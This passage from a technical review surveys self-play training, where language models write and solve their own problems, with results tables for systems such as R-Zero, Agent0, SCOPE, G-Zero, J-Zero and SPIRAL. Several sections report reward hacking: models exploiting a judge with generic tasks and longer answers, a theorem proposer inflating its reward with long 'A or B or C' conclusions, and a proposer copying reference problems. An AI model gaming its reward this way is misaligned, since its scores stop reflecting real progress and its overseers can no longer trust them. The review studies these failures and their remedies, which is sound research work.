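Agent0 uses the interpreter for calculations and, like R-Zero, treats the solver's majority answer as correct, though it gives less weight to questions on which the solver's answers agree less. The proposer gets R-Zero's reward plus a bonus for each time the solver runs code, up to four times per answer. Over three rounds, the average number of runs per task rose from 1.65 to 2.60. Because the bonus directly rewards running code, this increase alone doesn't show that the tasks were more useful. The first-round solver's pass rate fell from 64% to 51% on later tasks, which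 is better evidence that they were.

The average maths scores for Qwen3-8B-Base separate the effect of the tool from that of the training:

| Method | Maths |
|---|---|
| Untrained, no interpreter | 49.2 |
| Untrained, with interpreter | 53.2 |
| Absolute Zero | 52.6 |
| R-Zero | 54.7 |
| Agent0 | 58.2 |

Xia and colleagues report a relative improvement of 18% in maths, from 49.2 to 58.2. Giving the untrained model an interpreter accounts for four of those nine points, and training accounts for the other five. On the smaller Qwen3-4B-Base, Agent0 scored 52.5, compared with 47.0 for SPIRAL, which has a language model play games against itself.

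The benefit of training the proposer varies widely between these systems. In Absolute Zero, leaving it untrained lowered the general model's maths score by only 2.4 points, and Zhao and colleagues concluded that training it may not be the most important part. In R-Zero, the difference was 1.6 points for the larger model and 4.9 for the smaller one. In Agent0, the score dropped by 11.4 points to 46.8, below the 53.2 that the model scores with an interpreter and no training, which suggests that training on a poor curriculum can be worse than no training. R-Zero and Agent0 used the same starting model and the same seven maths tests, so the difficulty of the tests can't explain the gap between their results.

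### Software repair

In *Toward training superintelligent software agents through self-play SWE-RL*, a model creates its own repair problems by planting bugs in existing programs, then learns to fix them. As in the "reverse" game of Alice and Bob, a solution should always exist, because the program worked before the model changed it.

Software tests serve as the verifier. A useful bug makes a previously passing test fail, and a successful repair makes it pass again. Planting bugs avoids the work of collecting reported bugs and their fixes, which is how DeepSeek built its repair tasks. But planted bugs are limited to the kinds the model generates, and these may differ from the mistakes programmers make.

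### SCOPE: a copy of the model as judge

No test can determine whether a travel plan is sensible or an essay is good. Voting doesn't work either, because two good essays may share almost no sentences. *SCOPE* (Kwan, Gema and colleagues, 2026) replaces the verifier with a copy of the starting model whose weights stay fixed during training.

The challenger reads a Wikipedia article and writes a task based on it, such as a long question or a request for a summary or plan. The judge reads the same article and writes a list of criteria for a good answer. If the article is about a bridge, one criterion might be that the answer explains why the bridge closed. The solver doesn't see the article or the criteria and has to search for the information. The judge then marks each criterion as met or not met, and the answer's score is the share of criteria it meets.

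The challenger's reward has the same shape as R-Zero's and is highest when the solver's answers meet half of the criteria on average. The solver trains on tasks with average scores between 0.2 and 0.8. Kwan and colleagues call the method data-free, but here too the term has a narrow meaning, since the tasks and criteria depend on Wikipedia articles that people wrote.

Both models learned to exploit the judge. The challenger began to write generic tasks unrelated to the article, until the researchers had the judge reject them. The solver's answers grew longer because the judge tended to score long answers higher, so the researchers added a length penalty.

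The table gives average scores on eight tests of open-ended work. The last column shows the same models' scores after training on about 9,000 curated prompts. That training used the same model as judge, but more capable models wrote the criteria.

| Starting model | Untrained | SCOPE | Curated prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.4 | 34.8 | 33.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.7 | 43.1 | 41.5 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 30.7 | 38.5 | 39.0 |

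SCOPE therefore did about as well as training on curated prompts. Another language model, GPT-5.4 mini, graded these tests, and it may share some of the judge's preferences. Short factual questions are a more reliable test because they have known answers. SCOPE's models improved by 7.8 to 13.8 points on those questions and scored slightly higher than the models trained on curated prompts, though some of the gain comes from better searching.

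Kwan and colleagues found that the judge's main weakness was in writing good criteria, and it had less trouble grading answers against them. A wrong criterion misleads the solver even if the judge applies it perfectly.

### G-Zero: learning from hints

In *G-Zero* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), there is no verifier, vote or judge. The proposer writes a request together with a hint for answering it. The other model, the generator, first answers without the hint. The program then measures how much less likely the generator would have been to write that answer if it had seen the hint:

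δ = average over the answer's words of [log P(word without hint) − log P(word with hint)]

If the hint changes nothing, δ is 0. If it halves the probability of every token (a word or piece of a word), δ is log 2, or about 0.69. A large δ should mean the request was hard for the generator and the hint supplied something it lacked. The proposer earns δ minus penalties for long hints and repeated requests.

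The generator then answers again with the hint. Training on pairs of original and hinted answers makes the generator more likely to produce the hinted answer and less likely to produce the original, so that it eventually writes the better answer without help. Training uses only the half of the pairs with the lower δ. In the other half, the hint is more likely to have given the answer away, and the hinted answer may be too different from what the generator would write unaided.

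The method assumes, without checking, that the hinted answer is the better one. A confidently worded but mistaken hint can also change what the generator writes. Huang and colleagues prove that an idealised version of the method approaches the best possible policy, but the proof requires the hinted answer to be better in most pairs.

After two rounds, the average over seven scores rose from 33.95 to 35.43 for Qwen3-8B-Base and from 42.77 to 43.90 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. R-Zero's training lowered both averages, to 32.59 and 40.89. Four of the seven scores come from one test of following instructions, so the average is a weak measure of open-ended writing. On the only test of general conversation, the Llama model improved from 24.12 to 27.86, but the Qwen model fell from 8.94 to 8.47. The Qwen model's largest gain was in maths, where its score on the 2025 AIME competition rose from 7.19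 to 12.40, even though maths made up less than a tenth of its training pairs after the first round.

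## Why self-generated training stalls or collapses

Training on self-written problems often stops helping after a few rounds. A regret-based teacher may get stuck on levels its student can't improve at, and game-playing agents may cycle through the same strategies. A language model that writes its own problems can also collapse, meaning that it loses abilities it had before training.

Most attempts to prevent collapse have changed the reward. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) separates the effect of the reward from that of the data gate, which filters the proposer's tasks before they enter training.

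### The data gate experiments

Pu and colleagues used one small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, as both proposer and solver. As in Absolute Zero's deduction tasks, the solver predicts the output of a program that the proposer wrote. The researchers varied three things:

- **Gate:** When the gate is on, a program enters training only if it runs without errors and gives the same output twice. When it is off, any response in the right format enters.
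- **Solver's reward:** The solver answers each problem 16 times. It earns either 1 for each correct answer, or the share of the 16 answers that match the one it gave.
- **Proposer's reward:** The proposer earns 1 minus the solver's success rate. The program measures success against either the real output or the output the proposer claimed.

They tested seven of the eight combinations, on Python and on a small artificial language. The table gives accuracy after training:

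| Gate | Proposer's reward uses | Solver's reward | Python | Artificial language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| On | Real output | Correctness | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | Real output | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | Claimed output | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | Real output | Correctness | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | Claimed output | Correctness | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | Real output | Agreement | 0.002 | 0.38 |
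| Off | Claimed output | Agreement | 0.007 | 0.18 |

On Python, every gated run learned and every ungated run fell below 0.01. With the gate on, rewarding the solver for agreeing with itself worked almost as well as rewarding correct answers. But these runs still depended on a verifier, because the gate used Python to check the problems.

Without the gate, even the correctness reward failed on Python. The proposer wrote programs whose output can change between runs. For example, Python may print a set of words in a different order each time. The solver can't learn to predict the order, so it learns nothing useful from its reward.

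The artificial language rules out such programs. It has 15 operators, such as addition and maximum, and every valid expression gives a single integer. Without a gate, solvers in this language stayed near their starting accuracy when rewarded for correctness but collapsed when rewarded for agreement. So the paper's claim that no reward is sufficient without a gate holds for Python but not for every environment, because a correctness reward can prevent collapse if the language guarantees that each problem has one answer.

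The test in the artificial language had 150 problems, so the standard error is about 0.04. The fall to 0.18 is far too large to be due to chance, but the gated runs' gains of 0.07 to 0.10 are less certain.

### How agreement rewards wrong answers

Suppose a program's output is 7, but the solver answers 9 in ten of its sixteen attempts and 7 in the other six. Under the agreement reward, each wrong answer receives 10/16, or about 0.63, and each correct one receives 6/16, or about 0.38. The average reward is about 0.53. The learning algorithm raises the probability of answers that score above the average, so it makes 9 more likely.

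Eventually all sixteen answers are 9. Each then gets a reward of 16/16 = 1, the highest possible, although none is correct. Since every answer gets the same reward, the rewards no longer change the solver, and it keeps answering 9.

Pu and colleagues measured the difference between the solver's agreement reward and its accuracy. On Python, this gap reached about 1, its maximum, within roughly 200 training steps without the gate, but stayed near zero with it. A plausible reason is that correct answers to a well-defined problem all match, while mistakes differ, so the most common answer is usually right. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence that the gate works.

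Pu and colleagues also found that an ungated Python run with an agreement reward collapsed faster when the proposer's reward used real outputs. They think this proposer wrote cleaner problems, which let the solver reach agreement sooner. But in the artificial language, the solver's final accuracy was higher with the same kind of proposer (0.38 compared with 0.18), so the faster collapse may not generalise.

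### A leaking gate

A gate may also fail only some of the time. To test this, Pu and colleagues let a fixed share of rejected Python programs into training. The solver was rewarded for agreement, and the proposer's reward was based on the outputs it had claimed.

With a 5% leak, the gap between reward and accuracy on the training problems rose from 0.16 to 0.44, while accuracy on the output-prediction test barely changed, from 0.674 to 0.668. Test accuracy was still 0.651 with a 20% leak but fell to 0.004 with a 40% leak.

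A broader score, which included other tasks, revealed the failure even later. It started at 0.313 and fell below that only at a 70% leak. At a 40% leak it was 0.329, so anyone who compared it only with its starting value would have missed the collapse, although the score reached 0.619 with no leak. The gap during training gives the earliest warning, but measuring it requires correct answers, which a system that relies on agreement doesn't have.

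Pu and colleagues also tried a strict gate for 150 steps followed by a 5% leak. By step 500, accuracy was 0.481, compared with 0.686 for a run that kept the strict gate. A 5% leak throughout training had caused only a tiny loss of accuracy, so some of this difference may be variation between runs.

A strict gate prevents collapse but doesn't keep the solver improving. In the gated run with correctness rewards, the solver learned quickly for about 160 steps, while the proposer was still supplying new problems. It then improved more slowly on stored problems until about step 440, when it stopped improving. With a strict gate and no correct answers for either role, fewer than 1% of the proposer's outputs entered training in the late stages. Leaks of up to 20% didn't raise this share, and Pu and colleagues conclude that problems at the right difficulty were scarce.

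### Problems that become too similar

A proposer can also run short of useful problems by repeatedly writing the same few kinds. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (Dineen, RRV et al., 2026) studied this in R-Zero with 4B- and 8B-parameter models. Most of the loss of variety happened between the first and second rounds. The problems also became too easy, with the solver's average score rising from 0.50 to 0.86 for the 4B model and from 0.71 to 0.92 for the 8B model. The upper limit for training problems was 0.7.

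R-Zero already penalises repetition by comparing wording, but this can miss questions that require the same calculation. For example, a question about filling a tank and one about painting a fence may share few words but be solved the same way. In the experiments, a measure of distinct question types showed the loss of variety, while a measure of repeated phrases stayed flat.

The paper's remedy, vocabulary dropout, blocks a random 15% or 25% of the model's tokens while the proposer writes, apart from those needed for formatting. The blocked tokens change with every batch, so the proposer can't rely on one fixed template. The solver's average over six maths tests after five rounds was:

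| Training | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.1 | 38.9 |
| Ordinary R-Zero | 38.3 | 39.4 |
| 15% of tokens blocked | 39.3 | 41.1 |
| 25% of tokens blocked | 36.5 | 43.8 |

Blocking 25% helped the larger 8B model but hurt the smaller one. It also lowered the score by 1.4 points when an 8B proposer taught a 4B solver. Most of the 8B model's gain came from competition tests with few questions, and on one of them the ordinary R-Zero score had a standard error of nearly 8 points.

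A further experiment gives better evidence that the problems themselves had improved. Dineen and colleagues used another model to check the answers to the 8B proposers' final problems, kept only the problems whose answers it confirmed, and trained new 4B solvers on them. The solver trained on problems from vocabulary dropout averaged 41.3 on seven tests, compared with 38.2 for ordinary R-Zero. Dropout made the problems more varied but didn't make the proposers' answers more reliable. With or without it, the answers' accuracy fell from 56–81% in the first round to roughly 32–39% in the last.

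Loss of variety is probably harder to fix outside maths. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) still lists it as an open question for tasks without a verifier, where proposers tend to favour tidy, familiar problems.

### Problems that exploit the proposer's reward

Even a perfect verifier can't ensure that a problem is worth solving. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained a 7B model to prove theorems in Lean, a programming language whose compiler checks proofs. For each theorem the solver couldn't yet prove, the proposer wrote a related, simpler one. The proposer received a higher reward for theorems that the solver proved only occasionally.

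After about four million attempted proofs, the proposer had learned an easy way to earn this reward. More than 80% of its theorems ended in a string of alternatives ("A or B or C"), compared with fewer than 10% of the originals, and their conclusions were nearly ten times as long. The solver could prove more of these theorems, so it had more to train on, but it made less progress on the original ones. A gate like Pu and colleagues' wouldn't have stopped this, because the theorems were valid.

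Bailey and colleagues added a guide, a copy of the starting model that scores each new theorem for clarity and relevance to the original. The proposer's theorems then stayed close to the originals in length and form. However, the estimated long-run share of theorems solved was only slightly higher with the guide (67.1%) than without it (65.5%), and the researchers treat differences below 1.1 points with caution. People also first had to read generated theorems during a long trial run, find the flaws, and rewrite the guide's instructions.

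A simpler remedy is to leave the proposer untrained, so that it can't learn to exploit anything. This did worse than training the proposer without a guide, because the solver soon mastered the kinds of theorems the untrained proposer wrote.

The solver can also stall the loop. With one learning algorithm, its attempts at each theorem became nearly identical, so it proved most theorems either every time or never. The proposer got no reward in either case and stopped learning.

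*CompassPlay* (2026) rewards the proposer for problems that train the solver in the same direction as a set of reference problems does. This reward is closer to what researchers want than a success rate is, but the proposer can exploit it too. When the prompt included one of the reference problems, the proposer learned to copy it. Adding a bonus for novelty reduced the copying.

### Outside documents

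As in SCOPE, the proposer in *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) works from documents that the solver doesn't see. It uses a collection of 20,000 documents and takes each answer from the document, so the answer doesn't depend on a vote. In a test with a 4B model, average accuracy reached 43.9% with documents and 40.7% without.

The choice of reward mattered about as much. SPICE's reward is highest when the solver succeeds half the time. With documents available, it gave 44.9%, while Absolute Zero's reward gave 40.7%. A data gate may determine whether training collapses, but the reward also affects how much the solver learns.

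The advantage of documents is less clear for larger models. Liu and colleagues report 48.7% for SPICE and 46.3% for R-Zero with an 8B model. *Learning What to Practice* lists SPICE at 53.9% and R-Zero at 53.8%, but it uses a different set of tests and takes SPICE's scores from another paper.

### Filtering and records of past errors

*Learning What to Practice* introduces DiagEvo, which adds a record of past errors to R-Zero's loop. A separate language model compares a failed answer with one that matches the majority and looks for the first difference in reasoning. In one case, the solver had to solve

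log₂(x − 1) + log₂(x − 5) = 3

The algebra gives x = 3 ± 2√3, but only 3 + 2√3 is greater than 5, as the second logarithm requires. The solver skipped this check in its failed answer. DiagEvo recorded the missing check as a cause of errors, and the proposer wrote new problems that required it. Once the solver's answers to such problems agree at least 70% of the time on average, the proposer stops targeting that error directly.

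DiagEvo also rejects a problem unless the most common answer has at least 1.6 times as many votes as the next. This filter removes problems with close votes, such as five to four, but does not remove those where a wrong answer leads clearly, such as by five to two.

The researchers measured the effect on the voted answers by testing solvers on 200 questions whose answers people had checked. Without the record or the stricter filter, the share of correct voted answers fell from 83% after the first round to 65% after the fifth. The record raised the fifth-round figure to 72%, and adding the filter raised it to 75%.

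DiagEvo delayed the decline in maths scores but didn't prevent it. With the 8B model, its average score rose to 72.3% in round five and fell to 71.4% by round seven. Without the record of errors, the average peaked at 69.5% in round three and fell to 68.0% by round seven. The researchers could stop at the best round because they had 600 labelled questions to check progress, which a system without any human data wouldn't have.

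Keeping old problems can help, as can keeping old errors. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) trains a model on optimisation problems and discards those it solves in none or all of eight attempts. Removing the store of past problems lowered average accuracy from 81.6% to 72.9%, while leaving the proposer untrained lowered it to 75.1%.

### A judge that also trains

For open-ended work, a fixed judge limits progress once it can no longer distinguish the solver's better answers from its worse ones. Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *J-Zero*, therefore train the judge along with the proposer and solver. If the judge learned from its own scores, it could reinforce its own mistakes. J-Zero instead trains it on pairs of answers, using two assumptions about which is better:

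- The solver's answer is better than the proposer's, because only the solver trains to answer well.
- An answer assembled from solutions to smaller parts of the task is better than one the solver writes in a single attempt.

Chu and colleagues checked these assumptions with Claude Opus 4.8. It rated the solver's answer higher than the proposer's in 87.9% of pairs at first and about 66% later. It rated the assembled answer higher in only 21.1% of pairs in the first round, and this share did not exceed half until the fourth round. Many of the judge's early training examples therefore probably had reversed labels.

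J-Zero still improved through all ten rounds with a 4B model, while R-Zero and G-Zero peaked at the second round and then declined. The final scores show how much of the advantage came from training the judge:

| Method | Tasks with checkable answers | Open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 44.9 | 9.6 |
| R-Zero, best round | 49.6 | 12.7 |
| J-Zero with a fixed judge | 52.7 | 16.4 |
| J-Zero | 54.4 | 20.8 |

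The version of J-Zero with a fixed judge kept pace with the full version for three rounds and then levelled off. On checkable tasks, it achieved about two thirds of J-Zero's lead over R-Zero. On open-ended tasks, more than half the lead came from training the judge. J-Zero describes its method as zero-data, but its judge starts as an 8B model that other researchers had already trained to score answers. R-Zero has no such judge, so part of J-Zero's advantage comes from that earlier training.

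### Small models and short runs

The main evidence on collapse and its remedies comes from small models. Pu and colleagues tested a single model, with 4B parameters, and the solvers in the experiments on vocabulary dropout, theorem proving, SPICE, DiagEvo and J-Zero had at most 8B. A larger model might write valid problems more often, but it might also be better at finding flaws in the reward. Vocabulary dropout had different effects even between 4B and 8B, so these results are a poor guide to much larger models.

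Most of the runs were also short. J-Zero trained its solver for only 150 steps over ten rounds, whereas Pu and colleagues trained for up to 700. Bailey and colleagues ran about 200 rounds, and the problem with the proposer's behavior became obvious only partway through. Leading AI companies may have run much longer experiments, but outsiders can see only what those companies publish, as *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* points out.

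## Evidence on whether the agents become broadly general

A curriculum that avoids collapse can still produce a specialist. Researchers often call an agent general because it succeeds on something new, but "new" can refer to very different tests. An agent trained on small mazes might solve a larger maze, which is a new level of a known task. It can easily do this without being able to do anything else. An agent trained to fetch objects in a simulated world might learn to play hide-and-seek there, which is a new task in the same task space. A language model trained on card games might get better at algebra, which lies outside the task space.

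Three studies add to the evidence from earlier sections. *Kinetix* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) trained agents on random physics puzzles and tested them on puzzles that people had designed. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) had language models play games against themselves and then tested their reasoning. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) trained two networks from random weights and tested one of them on text, images, sound, code and DNA. The table sorts the main results by how much the test differed from the training.

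| What is new in the test | Training and test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The level | ACCEL's maze agents, in much larger mazes | 53% of episodes solved |
| The level | Sampling for Learnability's robots, on new maps | Usual average, better on each agent's worst maps |
| The task | XLand agent, on held-out games | Some reward on 95% of tasks |
| The task | AdA, on held-out tasks with unfamiliar rules | Improved within a few trials |
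| The task | Hide-and-seek agents, on five other tasks with the same objects | Slight gains on three |
| The task | Matthews and colleagues: random physics puzzles, then hand-made ones | Most small puzzles solved, few large ones |
| The domain | Absolute Zero: Python puzzles, then maths tests | Gains of 11 to 15 points for two Qwen models |
| The domain | Liu and colleagues: three simple games, then maths and science tests | Gains of 1 to 11 points |
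| The domain | Cowsik and colleagues: output of generated programs, then natural data | Better predictions than after training on random programs |

The evidence that agents generalize to new levels and new tasks is fairly strong, but it describes typical performance. KataGo, for example, is superhuman at Go but still loses to the ring attack, a legal strategy in the game it trained on. The evidence for generalization to new domains is harder to interpret because Absolute Zero and SPIRAL both started with models already trained on human text.

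### Hand-made puzzles in Kinetix

Every level in Kinetix consists of circles, polygons, joints and thrusters, which are enough to build a walking robot, a lunar lander or a pinball table. The goal is always to make the green shape touch the blue shape without touching anything red. The agent controls all the motors and thrusters. It gets a reward of 1 for success, −1 if the green shape touches red, and a small bonus for moving the green shape closer to the blue one.

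Matthews and colleagues generated levels at random, discarded those that could be solved by doing nothing, and trained agents for five billion steps. They then tested the agents zero-shot on 74 hand-made levels. Agents trained on small levels soon solved most of the small test levels. Agents solved some of the medium levels, and on the large ones they improved slowly and sometimes got worse again.

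The hand-made levels look nothing like random arrangements of shapes, but the generator could in principle have produced any of them. Kinetix therefore tests agents on new tasks within a known task space, and doesn't show that they can solve tasks outside it.

One comparison isolates the effect of task choice fairly cleanly, because it changed only the selection of levels and kept the generator, network and number of training steps the same. Sampling for Learnability beat random levels at all three level sizes. On large levels, agents trained on random levels did worse than a policy that chose its actions at random. Prioritized Level Replay and ACCEL brought no significant improvement over random levels, so the benefit depended on selecting levels with a signal that worked in this simulator.

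Matthews and colleagues also gave the agent more training on individual large levels. In one of them, a car has to back away from its goal to gain enough speed to jump a gap. An agent trained only on this level never reached the goal in a billion steps, because backing away reduces its reward. The general agent had never seen the level but made the jump about 5% of the time, and a little extra training on those successes made it reliable. This is good evidence that practice on other tasks can teach a skill that direct practice doesn't. But the effect was rare, appearing on only 2 of the 74 levels. On another level, the general agent learned more slowly than one starting from scratch.

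### From simple games to maths tests

SPIRAL uses three games: tic-tac-toe, a simple negotiation game, and Kuhn poker, which has a three-card deck. One language model plays both sides. It writes out its reasoning before each move and gets 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw.

The learning algorithm compares each result with a running average for the same role in the same game. If the first player in tic-tac-toe averages 0.4, a win in that role counts as 0.6 and a loss as −1.4. Without this correction, the model stopped writing out its reasoning, and its scores on reasoning tests fell.

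Liu and colleagues tested five models on six maths tests, a science test and a broad test of academic subjects. They also trained each model to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model. These are the average scores:

| Starting model | Before training | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
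| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

The first three are base models, trained to predict text, with little or no training in answering questions. They gained 8 to 10.5 points. The last two had already been trained to answer questions and gained 2.0 and 1.4 points. If the games taught a new way of reasoning, one would expect these two models to gain more. The games seem to have given the base models much of what ordinary post-training provides.

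Other results support the same conclusion. Training on Kuhn poker alone raised the 4B model's average to 43.4, so the other two games added about one point. Its score on the broad academic test rose from 47.2 to 57.7 after poker alone, although a model can't learn biology or law from poker. The lower score comes from a different testing procedure. In Pig Dice, a game outside the training set, the base model won 0.2% of games against Gemini 2.0 Flash. After training on any one of the three games, it won at least 97.6%, which suggests that it had learned something basic, such as how to follow rules and give a valid move.

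Liu and colleagues argue that the opponent's improvement also matters. They trained the model against a random player and two fixed language models. Training collapsed with the random player. The fixed models helped at first, but the gains then levelled off. The model's win rate against one of them, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, rose from 0% at step 16 to 62.5% by step 384, whereas its win rate in self-play stayed close to 50%.

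This is reasonable evidence that a well-matched opponent is better than a fixed one, but it doesn't separate the effect of the opponent's improvement from the other differences between the two set-ups. For example, a self-play game supplies both players' moves for training, and it pits the model against a style of play like its own. A fixed collection of opponents at many levels would be a fairer comparison.

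The researchers also looked for reasoning habits that carried over from the games to maths. They used a language model to label game transcripts and maths solutions from late in training. It detected case-by-case analysis in 72% of the transcripts and 71% of the solutions, and expected-value calculations in 78% and 28%. Games and maths can both call for these habits, so the overlap alone doesn't show that the trained model learned them from the games.

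### Learning to predict without human data

The study by Cowsik and colleagues, who include researchers at Tel Aviv University and Stanford, avoids the problem of earlier training on human text. Both of its networks start with random weights. A generator writes short programs, a machine runs them, and a learner predicts the output one byte at a time. (A byte is a number from 0 to 255, and computers store text, images and sound as bytes.)

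The programming language has eight basic instructions, for moving along a tape of numbers, adding or subtracting 1, looping, reading a random byte and printing. Ten more are shortcuts for common combinations. The program

+[.++]

sets a number to 1, then repeatedly prints it and adds 2, which gives 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on. The machine can run any string of instructions, so the generator never fails because of a syntax error.

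The generator can't simply earn reward for output that is hard to predict, or it would print random bytes, the equivalent of the television showing static. Its reward instead depends on how the learner's weights have been changing:

r = |⟨g, P·Δ⟩|

Here g is the gradient, the change in the learner's weights that would most affect its error on the new output. Δ is the change in the weights since the halfway point of training so far, and P adjusts the scale of each weight. Suppose the learner has two weights, P is 1 for both, and Δ is (2, 0). A program whose gradient is (0.5, 0) earns 1, while one whose gradient is (0, 0.5) earns nothing. The idea is that random bytes push the weights in no consistent direction and output the learner has already mastered hardly pushes them at all, so neither earns much.

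Cowsik and colleagues then measured how well the learner predicted natural data, without training it on any. Scores are in bits per byte, where lower is better and guessing evenly among all 256 byte values scores 8. The table shows results for models with a million parameters. In the middle column, the same rewards went to the wrong programs at random.

| Data | Self-play | Shuffled rewards | Random programs |
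|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | 5.34 | 5.96 | 7.75 |
| C source code | 4.16 | 4.79 | 7.92 |
| Images | 5.96 | 7.14 | 7.83 |
| 8-bit audio | 2.27 | 2.91 | 3.93 |
| Melodies | 2.20 | 3.26 | 7.09 |
| DNA | 2.29 | 2.50 | 3.02 |

Self-play beat random programs on every kind of data, even though both use the same programming language. With shuffled rewards, self-play still produced about three quarters of the improvement on text and a little over a third on images. Much of the benefit therefore didn't come from rewarding the right programs. It may come from other parts of the method, which replays old programs and deliberately keeps mutated ones of different lengths and loop depths.

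The predictions are also poor. A predictor using only the frequency of each character in English could score roughly 4.5 to 5 bits per byte on ordinary text, better than this small model's 5.34. The model was not trained on English and has to infer its patterns from the preceding few thousand bytes.

Larger runs did better, and the error fell along a smooth curve as computing power increased:

L(C) = E + A·C^(−α)

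C is the amount of computation, and E is the level that the error approaches but never goes below. For text, α was 0.123, so ten times the computation removes about a quarter of the error above E. With the exponents of 0.048 to 0.099 published for models trained directly on text, it removes 10% to 20%. These exponents describe only how fast the error approaches E, which should be higher for a model that has never seen any text.

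The learner could also infer simple rules from examples. After enough examples, it reversed strings and looked up pairs in a list almost perfectly, and it worked out how to add two bytes. Models trained on random programs showed little sign of this ability. Models trained on human-designed artificial grammars were good at looking up pairs but poor at the other tasks. They predicted text and code better than the self-play models, but were worse on images, music and speech.

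This is the clearest evidence so far that a self-generated curriculum can teach something useful in a different domain, though the models had fewer than 25 million parameters. The researchers chose the training settings using errors on text and DNA, so the results on images and sound are a stricter test. When a self-play model was then trained on natural data, it learned faster than one trained from scratch, but most of its lead had disappeared by the end. On audio, for example, it reached its final score after 320 million tokens instead of 496 million, not counting the self-play.

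### Arguments that generated tasks could lead to general intelligence

Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, argued that researchers might reach general AI sooner by automating its construction than by designing each part. The automated process would search for network architectures, learning algorithms and training environments together. He pointed out that learned solutions have repeatedly replaced hand-designed ones in machine learning, and that evolution produced general intelligence without a designer.

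Evolution shows that such a process can work, but not that repeating it is feasible. Evolution also took place in an existing physical world, while researchers have to supply a world or a program that generates one. The simulators described so far leave out almost everything that made intelligence useful to animals.

Hughes and colleagues argue that a superhuman intelligence would have to be open-ended from a human point of view, but that a model trained once on a fixed collection of data eventually stops producing anything new. They therefore propose combining models trained on human data with a process that keeps finding new problems.

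Even if this argument is right, it shows only that open-endedness is necessary for superhuman intelligence, not that it is sufficient. AlphaZero found chess ideas that were new to grandmasters, but its chess network can't play anything else. The argument gives researchers a reason to build systems that generate their own tasks, but experiments still need to test whether those systems become general.

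### The task space and other explanations for the gains

The simplest objection is that the task space limits what an agent can learn. Training in Kinetix, for example, cannot teach an agent what words mean. The program language used by Cowsik and colleagues largely removes this limit in principle, because its programs can represent any process a computer could carry out, but useful programs are hard to find. A search of 164 million random programs found no Fibonacci, geometric, quadratic or cubic sequences. Self-play runs had found all four by round 512, after about half a million new programs per run.

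Better search still can't supply facts. Cowsik and colleagues distinguish patterns such as copying and nesting, which recur in many kinds of data, from information about one particular world. A learner could discover the patterns from computation alone, but it has to get the information from contact with that world. The program space contains the rules of addition and, in principle, every possible map of Paris, but nothing in it indicates which map is correct.

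A second objection is that the agents improve, but for reasons other than the curriculum. One possible reason is variety, which seems to have helped both AdA and DeepSeek's language model. Another is computation, since DiCode's agents took more than three times as long to train as the agents they beat. With language models, much of the improvement may come from pretraining. Absolute Zero and SPIRAL both raised Qwen's scores much more than Llama's, though the Llama model in SPIRAL had already learned to follow instructions.

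These explanations can be true together, and task selection clearly mattered in Kinetix. But because there are several possible explanations, a higher score after training is weak evidence that the curriculum caused the improvement.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities

Researchers also disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a pretrained model new abilities or makes it use its existing ones more reliably. One way to test this is to let the model try each problem many times. If it succeeds with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving the problem at least once in k attempts is

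1 − (1 − p)^k

A base model that solves a problem 2% of the time will usually fail on a single attempt, but with 256 attempts it has a 99% chance of solving the problem at least once. Training that raises its success rate per attempt to 60% is very useful, but the model could already solve the problem given enough attempts.

Yue and colleagues (2025) compared models trained with reinforcement learning to their base models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the base models solved more when given many. Training had apparently made the models rely more on approaches that usually worked and less on others that occasionally did.

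NVIDIA researchers reached a different conclusion in *ProRL* (2025). They trained for longer on a wider range of tasks and reported that their model solved some problems that the base model failed in every attempt. This is evidence that training extended the model's abilities, though repeated failures don't prove that the base model had no chance of solving those problems. A problem that it solves once in 100,000 attempts would look impossible in any practical test.

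The rise in SPIRAL's average scores fits either view. Shao and colleagues (2025) found that even rewards unrelated to correctness could raise some models' scores, perhaps by making useful habits more frequent. Liu and colleagues reply that in their own experiment, training collapsed when a random opponent made the rewards arbitrary. This makes it unlikely that just any reward would have worked, but it doesn't show that self-play taught the model anything it couldn't already do.

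The dispute is about pretrained models. AlphaZero, the XLand agent and the Kinetix agents started with random weights, so they learned all their abilities in training. The Kinetix car also suggests how the two views might fit together. Reinforcement learning on the jump alone failed because there was no success to reinforce, but it worked once practice on other levels had raised the success rate to 5%. A curriculum could likewise take an agent from never solving a problem to solving it occasionally, after which ordinary training can raise the success rate further.

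### Comparison with today's most general models

The most general AI systems in 2026 learned from pretraining on vast amounts of human text and other data, followed by reinforcement learning, rather than from self-generated tasks alone. They can write software, discuss law and solve maths problems, and no agent trained only in a simulator comes close to that range.

They have also become good at working out the rules of an unfamiliar environment, the kind of problem AdA was built for. ARC-AGI-3, a set of two-dimensional puzzle games, measures how efficiently an AI system learns to play unfamiliar games. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7%, at a cost of $26,000. The model used the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games and lets it carry notes forward.

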